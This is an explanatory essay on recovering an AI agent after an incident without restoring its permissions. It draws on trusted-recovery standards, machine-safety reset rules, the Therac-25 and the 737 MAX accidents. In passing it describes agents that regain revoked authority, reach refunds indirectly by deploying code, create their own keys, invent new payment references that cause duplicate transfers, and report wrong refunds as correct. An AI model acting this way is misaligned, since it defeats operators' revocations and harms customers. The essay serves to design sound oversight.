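# Restoring an AI system after an incident without restoring its authority

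## Restarting a system and restoring its authority are separate decisions

In computing, recovery means bringing a system back into service after a failure or a security incident. Operators usually judge it by how soon the system runs again and how much data it lost. If the system can act on other systems, they must also decide what it may do once it is running. A guide in *The Rainbow Books*, the US government's series on computer security, describes the aim of "trusted recovery" as keeping a system's security and accountability properties intact through failures and interruptions. The Defense Department's evaluation standard required trusted recovery for the highest-rated systems. This long-standing concern applies directly to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools.

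Suppose a retailer runs an AI agent for customer service. The agent can read orders, issue refunds of up to $500, deploy code and create API keys (strings of characters that one program presents to another to gain access). At 14:00 the retailer stops the agent and withdraws its permissions because it has sent 40 refunds to the wrong accounts. An engineer then follows the usual practice for a broken system and restores the agent from the previous night's backup. By 15:00 the agent is running again, with its software, its memory of past conversations, the key it uses to call the payment service, and the table entry that allows refunds of up to $500. Because the backup held all of these in one image, restoring the software also restored the agent's permission to send refunds, though nobody had decided that it should have it back.

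A *permission* is a recorded decision that a system may perform a given kind of action on a given resource. Here, the permission is to issue refunds of up to $500. A *credential* is a key, token, password or certificate that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. If the retailer deletes the permission, the payment service may still accept the key. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), describes other cases in which a valid credential is not enough to show that an action is permitted, such as when somebody has revoked the grant behind it or another agent has already spent the full amount allowed for the task.

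*Authority* is wider than either. It is everything a system can currently cause to happen through its permissions, its credentials and the services that act for it. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro give the example of Bob, who has no permission to read a file but has the authority to read it because Alice, who does have permission, sends him copies of the text. In the retailer's case, suppose the agent has lost its refund permission but can still deploy code. It could then change a billing program that is allowed to send refunds, and the money would go out even though the permissions table listed no refund permission for the agent. Miller and Shapiro add that authority also depends on how the programs along the path behave. Permissions alone therefore allow only a cautious estimate, which can reliably rule out some authority but can show only that the rest is possible. Just after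 an incident, when nobody yet knows how the agent will behave, it seems wise to treat any authority it might have as authority it does have.

A *restart* makes a stopped system run again, whatever its permissions. A *return of authority* is a new decision, made after an incident, to let a system use a permission again. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that crash in the middle of a task. In its example, an agent saves a draft that has failed a required check, and a later tool call fails. Recovery software can restore the draft exactly, and the agent can then repair it and deliver a valid document, but the recovery is still wrong because the policy had ruled out continuing from that draft. In the paper's model, permission to continue from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a system's state) is decided when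 the failure occurs, based on the evidence and policy at that time, and is not a lasting property of the checkpoint.

### Two ways for a recovery to go wrong

At 15:00 the engineer brought about a *revived permission*, meaning a permission removed after an incident that becomes usable again without a new decision. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, call a closely related problem "Authority Resurrection" and produced it in a small test. After a rewind, an agent again held a single-use approval that it had already spent, and a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it in both attempts. When the service kept a list of spent approvals, it refused all of them. They also cite a reported fault in HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared in a database restored from a snapshot. The two attempts and the bug report show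 that revival happens, but they don't show how often.

A recovery can also leave the system with more authority than it had before the incident. If the restored agent won't start, the engineer might lend it an administrator's key, or rebuild it on a new cloud server whose default identity can access more of the retailer's systems than the old one could. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a task orders one isolated, read-only computing instance and the instance arrives with an administrator credential. Checks on the purchase cannot catch this, because the price, the order and the delivery receipt are all correct.

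*Privilege escalation* means gaining the ability to do more than current authorisation allows, so the revived refund permission counts as escalation, just as the administrator's key does. Most people would see the refund permission as a return to normal, because the agent held it at 13:59. But from 14:00 the retailer no longer authorises the agent to send any refunds. If the agent can send $500 at 15:00, it exceeds its authorisation by exactly as much as an agent that can send $500 without ever having had the permission. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines revoking as taking away previously authorised access. Any agent whose permission is revoked must have held it before, so having held it can hardly justify using it after revocation.

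An engineer's authority to restore backups does not by itself make the restore the retailer's decision to return the system's permissions. The engineer would also need the power to return permissions, and would have to use it knowingly. Someone who picks last night's image is choosing data, and probably could not list the permissions inside it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access for authority, including during recovery and maintenance, and to update any remembered result of a check whenever authority changes. A permission inside a backup is a remembered result that nobody has updated.

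### What a sound recovery has to satisfy

Two requirements rule these failures out.

1. After an incident, the system can use only permissions that someone has granted anew since the incident.
2. The recovery adds no permission that the system lacked before the incident, unless someone approves the addition as a separate change.

Let U be the set of permissions that the system can use at a given moment after the incident, directly or through services that act for it. Let G be the permissions granted since the incident, B the permissions it held before, and C the additions approved as separate changes. The requirements are U ⊆ G and U ⊆ B ∪ C. Neither implies the other, as four possible states of the refund agent show.

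| What the agent can do at 15:00 | Granted since 14:00? | Held before 14:00? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders, under a grant recorded at 14:40 | Yes | Yes | Meets both requirements |
| Refund up to $500, with the key from the backup | No | Yes | Revived permission |
| Refund up to $5,000, because the engineer set a new limit while rebuilding | Yes | No | Needs approval as a separate change |
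| Administer the server, through its default identity | No | No | Breaks both requirements |

The demand for fresh grants covers even permission to read orders, which lapses at 14:00. The reason again comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who recommend that lack of access be the default. When a mechanism grants access explicitly, a mistake tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. If the retailer forgets to grant the agent something it needs, a colleague complains that afternoon, but if it forgets to remove a permission, perhaps nobody finds out until the next incident.

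They also acknowledged that withdrawing access immediately can severely disrupt the person using it. Some evidence suggests that this disruption need not extend to legitimate recovery. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) put agents through recoveries in which authority had changed since the original approval, for instance because someone had revoked it or it had expired. With fixed checks, the system rejected none of 112 scripted operations that relied on outdated authority. When it checked current authorisation at each sensitive operation, including planned recovery steps, it rejected all 112. Legitimate recovery still went through in all 16 cases where authority remained valid, and in all 16 others once the system had refreshed outdated evidence about resources. These were local tests of scripted operations, so they don't show how well the method would work across a large company's services,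 where news of a revocation takes time to spread.

### How strict the rule should be

The rule against unearned return comes in three strengths. The mildest is *no automatic return*. A reboot, a restore, a synchronisation job or an expired timer cannot bring a permission back; somebody has to decide to restore it. This would have prevented the accident at 15:00, but it would not clearly prevent the agent from creating a new API key for itself, because that is a deliberate act of a kind the agent was once allowed to perform.

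*No return by the system's own action* closes that gap. Neither the agent nor anything under its control can make, trigger or forge the decision to restore its authority. Enforcing this is mostly a matter of where data is stored and who can write to it. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar finding about backups. Ordinary storage was enough to repair ordinary corruption, but only storage outside the compromised agent's reach survived an attack that also destroyed the backups. Restoring from that storage worked after all eight attacks tested. A permissions table also needs to be out of the agent's reach. If the refund agent can deploy code to the program that reads the table, the retailer's rule can't stop it from restoring its own authority.

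Under the strictest form, *no return at all for this version*, the current version of the agent never regains the permission, and only a changed version can be considered for it. This suits cases where the cause seems to lie in the model itself. The retailer must also define in advance what counts as a new version. If editing one line of the agent's instructions is enough, the rule prevents almost nothing, but if only a newly trained model counts, refunds may stay with human staff for months. The strictness can vary by permission, and probably should. For example, the retailer might choose no automatic return for reading orders and no return at all for creating keys.

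### What AI agents add

Much of this would also apply to an ordinary payment program, but an AI agent's actions are harder to predict. Zhou and Zhang observe that in conventional distributed software the code determines which component calls which, whereas an agent decides what to do as it runs, based on its instructions and whatever it reads. An agent that has lost the refund permission but still has the task of satisfying customers may try store credit or a request to another agent. After a timeout, it may change a request, split it or switch tools, and the receiving service then no longer recognises the repeat. Zheng and colleagues found this in a simulated bank, where a restored agent made up a new reference number for a payment it had already sent. All 10 runs that included a restore produced duplicate transfers, compared with none of the 10 runs without one.

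Agents also carry memory from one run to the next. If hostile text, or a false record of which account belongs to which customer, entered the refund agent's memory weeks ago, last night's backup contains it and the restored agent will read it. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers published up to March 2026. None of the 12 defence systems they compared protected the integrity of memory, and none of the 10 benchmarks measured the revocation of permissions or recovery after a compromise. Researchers have since begun to test revocation during recovery, but the neglect of memory is harder to excuse because attacks through memory had already been documented.

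An agent can also create its own credentials. A key that the refund agent created at 13:50 is not on any list of keys that the retailer issued to it. Zhu and Wang include accounts, hosted services, computing power and other agents among the things an agent can acquire during a task, and they propose quarantining each acquisition until a separate decision makes it usable. In one of their cases, a buyer gets a refund, but the credential that came with the purchase still works.

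A restart fixes many ordinary faults by clearing the bad state that caused them, but it does not change a disposition in the model. If the agent misdirected 40 refunds because its model misreads a certain kind of order, the restarted agent has the same model and will misread the next one. A restart also leaves the disposition in place when the incident was the system's own conduct, as when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. At 14:00 the retailer cannot know whether the fault is in the model, the memory or a corrupted table of orders, so it has to plan for the possibility that the backup will not fix it.

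### The order of work

Chen and colleagues advise operators to plan recovery when they deploy an agent, so that nobody has to improvise it after an incident. The retailer might first restart its refund agent in *restricted mode*, in which the agent can take only a short list of low-risk actions, such as reading orders and writing to a log. The restriction has to be enforced outside the agent, because the old credentials still work at this point. The retailer would then revoke those credentials at the services that accept them, since deleting the agent's copy of a key leaves every other copy valid. It would restore data only after that, because a key in the backup would otherwise work until it was revoked.

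Some refunds may still be in progress at 14:00, because revoking a credential does not cancel requests the agent has already submitted. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) start from nearly the same situation, in which a service commits a refund, the acknowledgement is lost, and the party the agent was working for loses write permission before a replacement process takes over. They treat finding out what happened to the old refund and obtaining authority for a new one as separate decisions, and in their test design read-only permission is enough for the inquiry. The retailer can therefore trace all 40 refunds without enabling the agent to issue another.

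The retailer decides last which permissions to restore, because the decision depends on the results of the other tasks, and it considers each permission separately. It might let the agent issue refunds again after a week, with a limit of $50. The agent might never regain the power to create API keys, but it could still answer most customers without it.

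## Restarting in a restricted state until someone resets it

If the retailer in the invented example restarts its refund agent in restricted mode, it needs to decide beforehand what the mode allows and what ends it. Computer security and machine safety both have standards for restarting a stopped system. These standards were developed for different dangers, and they differ on how much a person must do before the system returns to normal operation.

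### Trusted recovery

The Orange Book, a Defense Department standard first published in 1983, ranks systems in divisions from D up to A and requires trusted recovery only in the two highest classes, B3 and A1. A single sentence requires procedures or mechanisms to assure "recovery without a protection compromise" after a failure or other discontinuity. *A Guide to Understanding Trusted Recovery in Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1991), the Rainbow Books volume on the subject (NCSC-TG-022), explains this requirement to manufacturers and evaluators.

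Gligor separates failures that designers anticipate from those they don't. The system should handle the anticipated ones itself. For the rest, which should occur only once or twice a year in a well-designed system, administrators follow written procedures. He describes three kinds of recovery. In a *reboot*, the system detects the problem, shuts down in an orderly way and starts again. In an *emergency restart*, which follows an uncontrolled crash, the system enters a maintenance mode, repairs its data automatically and then starts. In a *cold start*, the automatic repair has failed and an administrator has to repair the system from maintenance mode.

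A reboot or an emergency restart aborts every user's programs, and users start them again if they still want them. This is partly necessary because a crash usually wipes the working memory that those programs relied on. An AI agent's unfinished tasks are more likely to survive on disk, so the retailer would have to impose the same rule deliberately. An agent that restarts with its old task list can resume sending refunds as soon as it has the means. It should instead start with an empty list, and a person should assign each new task.

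Before normal operation resumes, the recovery software must establish that the system is in a secure state. Gligor uses two kinds of test. An *invariant* is a condition that every secure state satisfies, such as that all user identifiers are unique. A *constraint* compares the states before and after a change, such as that a file's new security level must be at least as high as its old one. A recovered system can satisfy all its invariants and still violate a constraint. In Gligor's example, the power fails while the system is writing a new security level to disk, which leaves a mixture of the new level and the old. The mixture may be a valid level, so no invariant fails, but it may protect the file less than the old level did.

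The revived refund permission is a failure of this kind. Let L be the agent's refund limit in dollars. The retailer's invariant is 0 ≤ L ≤ 500. Its constraint after the incident is that L cannot rise without a new grant:

L(after the restore) ≤ L(before the restore)

When the retailer withdrew the permission at 14:00, L became 0. The restore at 15:00 set it to 500, which satisfies the invariant, so inspecting the restored system alone reveals nothing wrong. Finding the error requires comparing 500 with the limit just before the restore. The restore overwrote that limit, so the comparison is possible only if the retailer kept a copy elsewhere. Gligor also warns that the old values may be gone after a failure, and then nobody can verify the constraint.

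The order of the repairs also matters, because the system may crash again halfway through. Administrators should be able to rerun a recovery procedure after repeated crashes without leaving the system worse off. Gligor also describes a safe order for writing to disk. When a system deletes a file, it should first erase the directory entry that points to the file and then free the space. When it creates a file, it should write the entry last. A crash between steps then leaves a file that nobody can reach, whereas the opposite order could leave an entry pointing to another user's data. When the retailer restores the refund permission, it can likewise set the new limits first and add the permission last, so that an interruption leaves the agent with too little access.

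Maintenance mode differs from the restricted mode the agent needs. It keeps ordinary users out, but the recovery tools must reach all storage, so the system disables most of its protection mechanisms. Gligor therefore reserves the tools for administrators and wants the recovery code searched for hidden malicious functions. An AI agent under suspicion should never run in that mode. Engineers could easily overlook this because they now routinely ask coding agents to help repair broken systems. If they asked the agent that the retailer stopped at 14:00 to help, it would have wider access during the repair than before the incident.

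### The four components of FPT_RCV

Common Criteria (2022), the international catalogue of security requirements that succeeded the Orange Book, covers trusted recovery in a family of requirements called FPT_RCV. Whoever writes a product's security specification picks components from the catalogue and fills in their blanks, such as the list of failures covered. Evaluators then check the product against that specification.

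FPT_RCV.1, *manual recovery*, is the simplest component. After any failure on the list, the product enters a maintenance mode from which it can return to a secure state, but it need not offer automatic recovery. A payment service built to this component would wait after a listed failure for an administrator to deal with the problem.

FPT_RCV.2, *automated recovery*, requires the product to return to a secure state by itself after at least one kind of failure. If it cannot, it enters maintenance mode. The recovery method can be drastic; according to the application notes, a product could recover by deleting every object and going back to a known secure state.

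FPT_RCV.3, *automated recovery without undue loss*, rules that out. The specification must set a numeric limit on how much data the recovery may lose, and the product must be able to determine which objects it could and could not recover. The second requirement would be useful to the retailer even if a person did the recovery, since someone has to know which refund records survived.

The fourth component, *function recovery* (FPT_RCV.4), is separate from this sequence and applies to particular functions. For the failures listed, the function either completes successfully or returns to a consistent and secure state. A refund function of this kind would either send the money and record the payment, or do neither.

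The notes call manual recovery the "least desirable" of the options because it rules out unattended use. That judgement is about usefulness, and having to wait for a person is a real drawback. But it also assumes that software can tell when the product is secure again. Common Criteria is more cautious about who restores the product. If a product doesn't control access to maintenance mode, any user may restore it, which the notes describe as probably undesirable because that user could configure the product in a way that breaks its security requirements.

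These components contain little about permissions. The suggested audit events are the failure, its type and the resumption of regular operation. A log could record all of these without showing that the product had resumed with a permission someone withdrew an hour earlier. The closest thing to a restricted mode is in another family, FPT_INI, which covers start-up. A specification can require a product that detects an error during start-up either to halt or to finish starting with reduced functionality.

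FPT_RCV.1 used to require maintenance mode after every failure or discontinuity. An official interpretation, Common Criteria's *When can the FPT_RCV dependency on FPT_TST be argued away?* (2003), limited this to the failures on a list and dropped the rule that a product with trusted recovery must also include the catalogue's self-tests. The start-up family is newer and does not appear in the contents of Common Criteria (2006). ISO, the international standards body, publishes the same catalogue under the number ISO/IEC 15408-2. The 2022 versions do not differ in content, according to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025). The current fifth edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), appeared in May 2026 and places the application notes inside each family instead of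 in annexes.

Since 2003, the list has largely determined which failures lead to a restricted restart. The catalogue's examples include a power failure and a full audit log. The list may also read "any failure or discontinuity", which seems the better choice for an AI agent because few people would have thought to list a failure such as sending valid refunds to the wrong accounts.

### Failing in a known state

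NIST, the US standards institute, has two related controls in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, revision 5, 2020). Under SC-24, "Fail in Known State", an organisation specifies which state a component should enter when it fails, which failures this applies to, and what information about the system's state must be preserved. Under CP-12, "Safe Mode", it specifies the conditions that trigger a safe mode and the restrictions that apply in it. NIST's examples for safe mode are military operations, space flight, nuclear power plants and air traffic control. NIST includes SC-24 in its baseline for high-impact systems, but CP-12 isn't in any baseline, so organisations adopt a safe mode only if they decide they need one.

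Both controls cover how a system enters safe mode, but neither specifies what should end it. An organisation could comply with CP-12 while letting a timer end safe mode. SC-24 preserves information to make the restart less disruptive, and an engineer could reasonably count the agent's permissions as part of the state to preserve. The retailer should preserve the record of the agent's actions but not its permissions.

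### The manual reset

Machine safety offers the most guidance on how a system should leave the restricted state. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, covers what happens after a safeguard stops a machine, for example because someone opened a gate or stepped through a light beam. The machine must stay stopped until it is safe to restart. If the risk assessment requires it, a person must then confirm the end of the stop by a *manual reset*, a deliberate act on a separate, hand-operated device.

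The reset works only if all the safety functions and safeguards are operative. It must not set anything in motion by itself. It only makes the control system ready to accept a separate start command, so a person has to act twice before the machine moves. The 2015 edition also required the control system to accept the reset only when the operator released the button, so a jammed button could not count as a reset.

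The reset button has to be outside the danger zone, in a place where the operator can see that nobody is inside. If part of the zone is hidden, the standard calls for a special procedure. One solution uses two buttons. The operator looks around inside the zone and presses the first button there, then leaves and presses the second one outside within a limited time.

Common Criteria favors automatic recovery, while ISO 13849-1 often requires a person, because the two kinds of recovery have to establish different things. A file system can check its own tables for consistency, but a press usually can't reliably detect whether a mechanic is still lying behind it, so someone has to look. The refund agent is much closer to the press. Checking its files can't establish whether its next refund will go to the right customer, because that depends on facts outside the agent.

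### Therac-25: one key to resume

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, massively overdosed six patients between 1985 and 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

The machine responded to faults in two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset before the machine could run again. After a "treatment pause", used for faults that its designers considered minor, the operator only had to press P for "proceed", and treatment resumed with all the earlier settings. Operators could do this up to five times before the machine suspended treatment.

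In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine shut down five seconds into a treatment. It displayed "no dose" and a treatment pause, so the operator pressed P to resume. The same thing happened each time she tried again, and after the fifth pause the machine suspended treatment. The hospital called a technician, who found nothing wrong. The manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with around 200 in a typical single treatment.

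In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and a display showing that it had delivered only a small part of the dose. The operator pressed P. The patient was alone in a shielded room that the operator could monitor only by video and intercom, and that day the video was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He had already felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up when the second burst hit him, and he died five months later.

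Pauses were routine, which helps explain why operators resumed treatment. A therapist at another clinic reported that on some days the machine produced an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions, which staff attributed to underdosing. Pressing P was a deliberate human act, but it failed as a safeguard because the operator could not see the patient, the only evidence came from the machine that had malfunctioned, and the same keystroke both cleared the fault and turned on the beam.

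The limit of five did little good because it capped the number of attempts regardless of whether another attempt was sensible, and a single one could be fatal. Under the corrective plan that followed, every interruption related to dose measurement caused a treatment suspend, and operators had to re-enter all the settings before restarting. The manufacturer also added a hardware shutdown circuit that worked independently of the software.

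### MCAS: authority that came back after each correction

A person pressed the key each time on the Therac-25, whereas on the Boeing 737 MAX each correction by the pilots caused the software to regain its authority. The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function that lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. It acted only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, and it originally relied on one sensor at a time.

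When MCAS activated, it turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full activation took a little over nine seconds. The pilot could use the electric trim switch on the control wheel to interrupt MCAS and turn the stabiliser back. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, if the sensor still indicated too steep an angle, MCAS could activate again and turn the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees.

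The limit of 2.5 degrees therefore applied to each activation and put no bound on the total. If the pilot takes back c degrees after each full activation, then after n rounds the stabiliser has moved by

n × (2.5 − c) degrees

A pilot who reverses 1.5 degrees after each activation ends each round with the stabiliser one degree further nose-down. Gates (2019) reported in the *Seattle Times* that the stabiliser could move just under five degrees nose-down at most, so two activations without a correction would move it almost all the way. He also found that Boeing had assumed a limit of 0.6 degrees in its safety analysis and had not considered that the system would reset each time a pilot responded.

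On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave far too high a reading for the angle of attack. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the pilots countered it repeatedly until they lost control and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The accident report by KNKT (2019), Indonesia's transport safety committee, shows that the aircraft had had the same problem the evening before. That evening's crew turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches. When they turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so they switched it off for the rest of the flight. They mentioned neither the switches nor the continuous stall warning in the maintenance log. Technicians worked on the other faults the crew had reported, their ground tests were satisfactory, and the aircraft left the next morning with MCAS fully active.

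The evening crew had in effect withdrawn MCAS's authority to move the stabiliser, but only for as long as the switches stayed in position. When the switches were moved back, MCAS regained that authority without anyone deciding to restore it, and the next crew could not have known that there was a decision to make.

The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, also used the cutout switches. Flight recorder data in Ethiopia's preliminary accident report (2019) suggest that they later turned the electric trim back on, probably because they could not move the stabiliser by hand. This reactivated both their own trim switches and MCAS, which moved the stabiliser nose-down about five seconds after their last trim input. On the MAX, the cutout switches controlled both the pilots' electric trim and the automatic trim, so the crew could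 not regain the electric trim they needed without also reactivating MCAS, which was endangering them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the redesign. The new software compares two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they disagree by too much. MCAS can activate once each time the sensors detect a steep angle, and again only after the aircraft has returned to a low angle. A pilot's correction no longer lets it activate again. The software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column.

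### A restricted mode for the refund agent

For the refund agent, the payment service and the retailer's other services would enforce the following list.

| Function | On restart | Act that ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Allowed, under a grant made since 14:00 | None needed |
| Look up past refunds | Allowed, read-only | None needed |
| Write to the incident log | Allowed, but it cannot change or delete entries | None: the restriction is permanent |
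| Answer customers | Drafts only, which an employee reads and sends | A recorded decision that it may send replies of a named kind |
| Use its old memory | Refused; it starts with an empty one | A recorded decision after someone has inspected the old memory |
| Issue refunds | Refused by the payment service | A new grant with a limit per refund and a limit on the total, then a separate command assigning the first refund |
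| Deploy code | Refused | A new grant for a named program, then a separate command for each deployment |
| Create API keys | Refused | None for this version of the agent |

Each restriction ends only through the act listed in its own row. On Flight 302, one pair of switches restored two functions together. A single "resume normal operation" button would do the same for the agent. An employee who pressed it so that customers could get answers again would also restore the agent's ability to issue refunds.

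No entry in the last column is a restart, a timer or a successful self-test. If the agent crashes at 15:20 or an engineer moves it to another server, it comes back in restricted mode. The simplest way to achieve this is to always start the agent in restricted mode and have the services refuse anything beyond that mode unless they find a grant made since the incident. Unlike on the Lion Air aircraft, the restriction then doesn't depend on anyone remembering a switch.

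In the table, refunds require two steps, following ISO 13849-1. The new grant lets the payment service accept refunds from the agent, but no money moves until someone assigns the agent a refund. Without this separation, refund requests queued since 14:00 could go out as soon as a manager signed the grant, even though the manager meant only to permit refunds in general and nobody had reviewed those requests.

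The person who restores the agent's authority, wherever they work in the company, also has to be able to see the danger. Comparing the payment service's own ledger with the customers' account details is the equivalent of having a clear view of the danger zone. The agent's summary of its refunds is not a substitute, for the same reason that the dose display wasn't one in Tyler. If the agent confused two customers' accounts, it will report in its summary that each refund went to the right account. If the ledger is incomplete, for example because a bank reports failed payments a day late, the retailer needs an extra step, such as waiting for the bank's report.

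Employees will spend the afternoon of the incident recovering money from the wrong accounts. Their corrections must not restore any of the agent's authority, but under many ordinary designs they would. Suppose the retailer limits the agent to $1,000 of outstanding refunds. Each time an employee reverses a wrong refund of $500, the outstanding amount falls by $500 and the agent can send another. Each correction would allow the next error, as the Lion Air pilots' corrections did. The limit should count everything the agent has sent since the grant, including refunds that someone later reversed.

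The new grant needs a limit on the total because the limit per refund didn't cap the overall loss. Forty refunds of up to $500 can come to $20,000, even if each is within the rules. If the new grant allows $50 per refund and $500 in total, the agent can lose at most $500 before someone has to make another decision. After a second incident, the agent should return to restricted mode at once. Allowing a fixed number of retries is dangerous because staff can come to treat them as part of the normal procedure, as they did with the Therac-25.

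Even with the table, if the agent enters restricted mode several times a week, mostly for trivial reasons, the people who reset it will learn to sign without looking, as the radiation therapists learned to press P. The retailer can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by keeping trivial faults out of the procedure and requiring the person to enter the new limits afresh instead of confirming the old ones. The corrected Therac-25 similarly made operators re-enter the settings.

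### When the restored state is itself at fault

Trusted recovery takes a system from a faulty state to a good one, which may be a clean start or a saved checkpoint. Common Criteria describes the good state as one in which the security data are consistent and the security functions can correctly enforce the policy. Suppose the retailer's system fully meets this description. The agent's files match the originals, the permissions table is correct, and the payment service rejects everything the table does not allow. The agent may still misread a certain kind of order, because the original model had that tendency and an exact restore preserves it.

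Gligor acknowledges a similar problem in ordinary software, where a recovered system can be secure and still violate the integrity requirements of the applications running on it. He accepts this because the Orange Book does not cover those requirements, and because applications such as databases have their own recovery mechanisms. Databases can have them because their designers can specify what makes a state correct, for instance that debits equal credits. Gligor also writes that without invariants nobody can determine whether a recovered state is secure. For a language model, nobody can yet write down a condition on its parameters that holds exactly when the model will match every refund to the right account.

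The expected failures also differ. The Common Criteria interpretation of 2003 describes the failures that FPT_RCV addresses as easy to detect, such as power interruptions, hardware faults and administrators' mistakes. The 40 refunds were hard to detect because each was a well-formed request within the limit, from an agent that had permission to make it.

The manual reset used in machine safety doesn't close this gap. The person resetting a machine checks that the safeguards work and that nobody is in the way, then assumes the machine will do what its designers intended. That assumption was wrong in both accidents. The technician in Hamilton found nothing wrong with the machine. On Lion Air Flight 610 the sensor was faulty, but MCAS responded to its reading as designed, and restarting the flight computer would have brought back the same design. In each case, a different version of the system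 eventually changed the outcome. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months and let it fly again only with the new software. This amounts to the strictest rule open to the retailer, which is not to let this version return at all.

Restricted mode is still useful against a fault in the model, because it limits the damage without anyone having to know the cause. For example, an agent that cannot send refunds cannot misdirect them. A recovery is usually considered successful when the system is exactly as it was before the failure. But that can't justify lifting the agent's restrictions, because the agent was in that same state when it sent the 40 refunds.

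## Deciding which failures may recover automatically

Keeping an agent in restricted mode until a person acts takes time, and many stops don't justify the delay. The refund agent also stops when its server runs out of memory or when the payment service is too busy to answer. If the retailer treats every stop like the one at 14:00, it spends hours on review after each brief overload. But the agent can be sending wrong refunds again two minutes after someone notices them if the retailer lets it resume automatically after every stop.

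The retailer should decide in advance how to handle each type of failure. During an incident, everyone can see the queue of waiting customers, while the next wrong refund is only a possibility, so people deciding then will tend to prioritise the queue. Chen and colleagues observe that current agent platforms offer much less guidance on setting such policies than on the mechanisms that enforce them. They also propose scoring platforms on mean time to recovery. Used alone, that measure favours automatic return, because a two-minute recovery scores better than a four-hour one regardless of what the agent does next.

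### What waiting costs

*Availability* is the share of time during which a system is in service. Suppose the agent stops 12 times a year. If it returns automatically after 2 minutes each time, it loses 24 of the year's 525,600 minutes:

1 − 24 / 525,600 ≈ 99.995%

If a person reviews every stop and takes 4 hours, the agent loses 48 of the year's 8,760 hours:

1 − 48 / 8,760 ≈ 99.45%

A contract that promised 99.9% uptime would allow less than nine hours of downtime a year, and the downtime from reviewing every stop would far exceed that.

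Both figures treat the agent as a single thing that is either on or off. The retailer could instead bring back order-reading within 2 minutes and refunds only after the review. Customers could then ask about their parcels for 99.995% of the year, and the loss of 48 hours would fall on refunds alone. If refunds make up a tenth of the agent's work, the loss weighted by work is

0.9 × 0.4 hours + 0.1 × 48 hours = 5.16 hours

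which gives an availability of about 99.94%. The real loss is smaller still if employees send the urgent refunds themselves.

After an incident, the AI system needs a new grant even to read orders. The retailer did not record that grant until 14:40 on the day of the 40 refunds. Issuing the grant within two minutes is realistic if the retailer has drafted it in advance and an on-call employee only has to check and sign it.

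The Californian utility PG&E makes a similar trade-off between service and safety on power lines in areas at high risk of wildfire, where more sensitive settings shut off the power faster. By its own count, these lines had 65% fewer reportable ignitions in 2024 than the average for 2018 to 2020. That figure probably overstates the effect of the settings, because the company was also clearing vegetation and strengthening its lines. Some customers had more frequent and longer outages because of the settings, according to the Paso Robles Daily News, and the company was adjusting the sensitivity of each device to the fire risk on its circuit. The retailer can similarly vary how strict it is with each permission.

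### When a review is worth the delay

Let p₀ be the probability of repeated harm if a permission returns at once, and p₁ the probability if it returns after a review. Let L be the loss if the harm happens again, c the hourly cost of waiting, and t the delay in hours. The retailer should withhold the permission when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c × t

Suppose a repeat of the incident would cost $400,000, because the agent would send 800 wrong refunds of $500 over a weekend. If the review takes 4 hours and waiting costs $5,000 an hour, the delay costs $20,000, or 5% of that loss. The review is therefore worth the wait if it lowers the probability of a repeat by more than 5 percentage points.

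The rule depends on the fall in probability, which can be small even when the danger is great. If a review would lower the probability only from 30% to 28%, the rule favours returning the permission at once. But the expected loss after the review would still be $112,000, and the permission may not be worth that much to the retailer. The rule compares returning now with returning later, so the retailer must decide separately whether to return the permission at all.

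Applying the rule to one permission at a time makes both decisions easier. Suppose $4,000 of the hourly cost comes from customers who can't get any answer and only $1,000 from late refunds. The threshold for refunds drops to 1 percentage point, since $1,000 × 4 / $400,000 = 0.01. If misuse of order-reading would cost $10,000, its threshold is $4,000 × 4 / $10,000 = 1.6. A probability can't fall by more than 1, so waiting for the review before restoring order-reading is never worthwhile. A retailer that could only switch the whole agent on or off would have to either delay order-reading until after the review or risk restoring refunds before it.

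By the same rule, another hour of review is worthwhile only if it is likely to lower the probability by more than c / L, which is a quarter of a percentage point for refunds. Reviewers should therefore make a decision once they stop finding anything new.

### Uncertain probabilities and irreversible harm

The retailer can estimate the cost of waiting from its sales records, but it has much less evidence for p₀ and p₁ because it has had only one incident of this kind. If its managers think a review lowers the probability by between 1 and 20 percentage points, the benefit is between $4,000 and $80,000. The delay costs $20,000, which is within that range, so they can't use the rule to determine whether the review is worth the delay.

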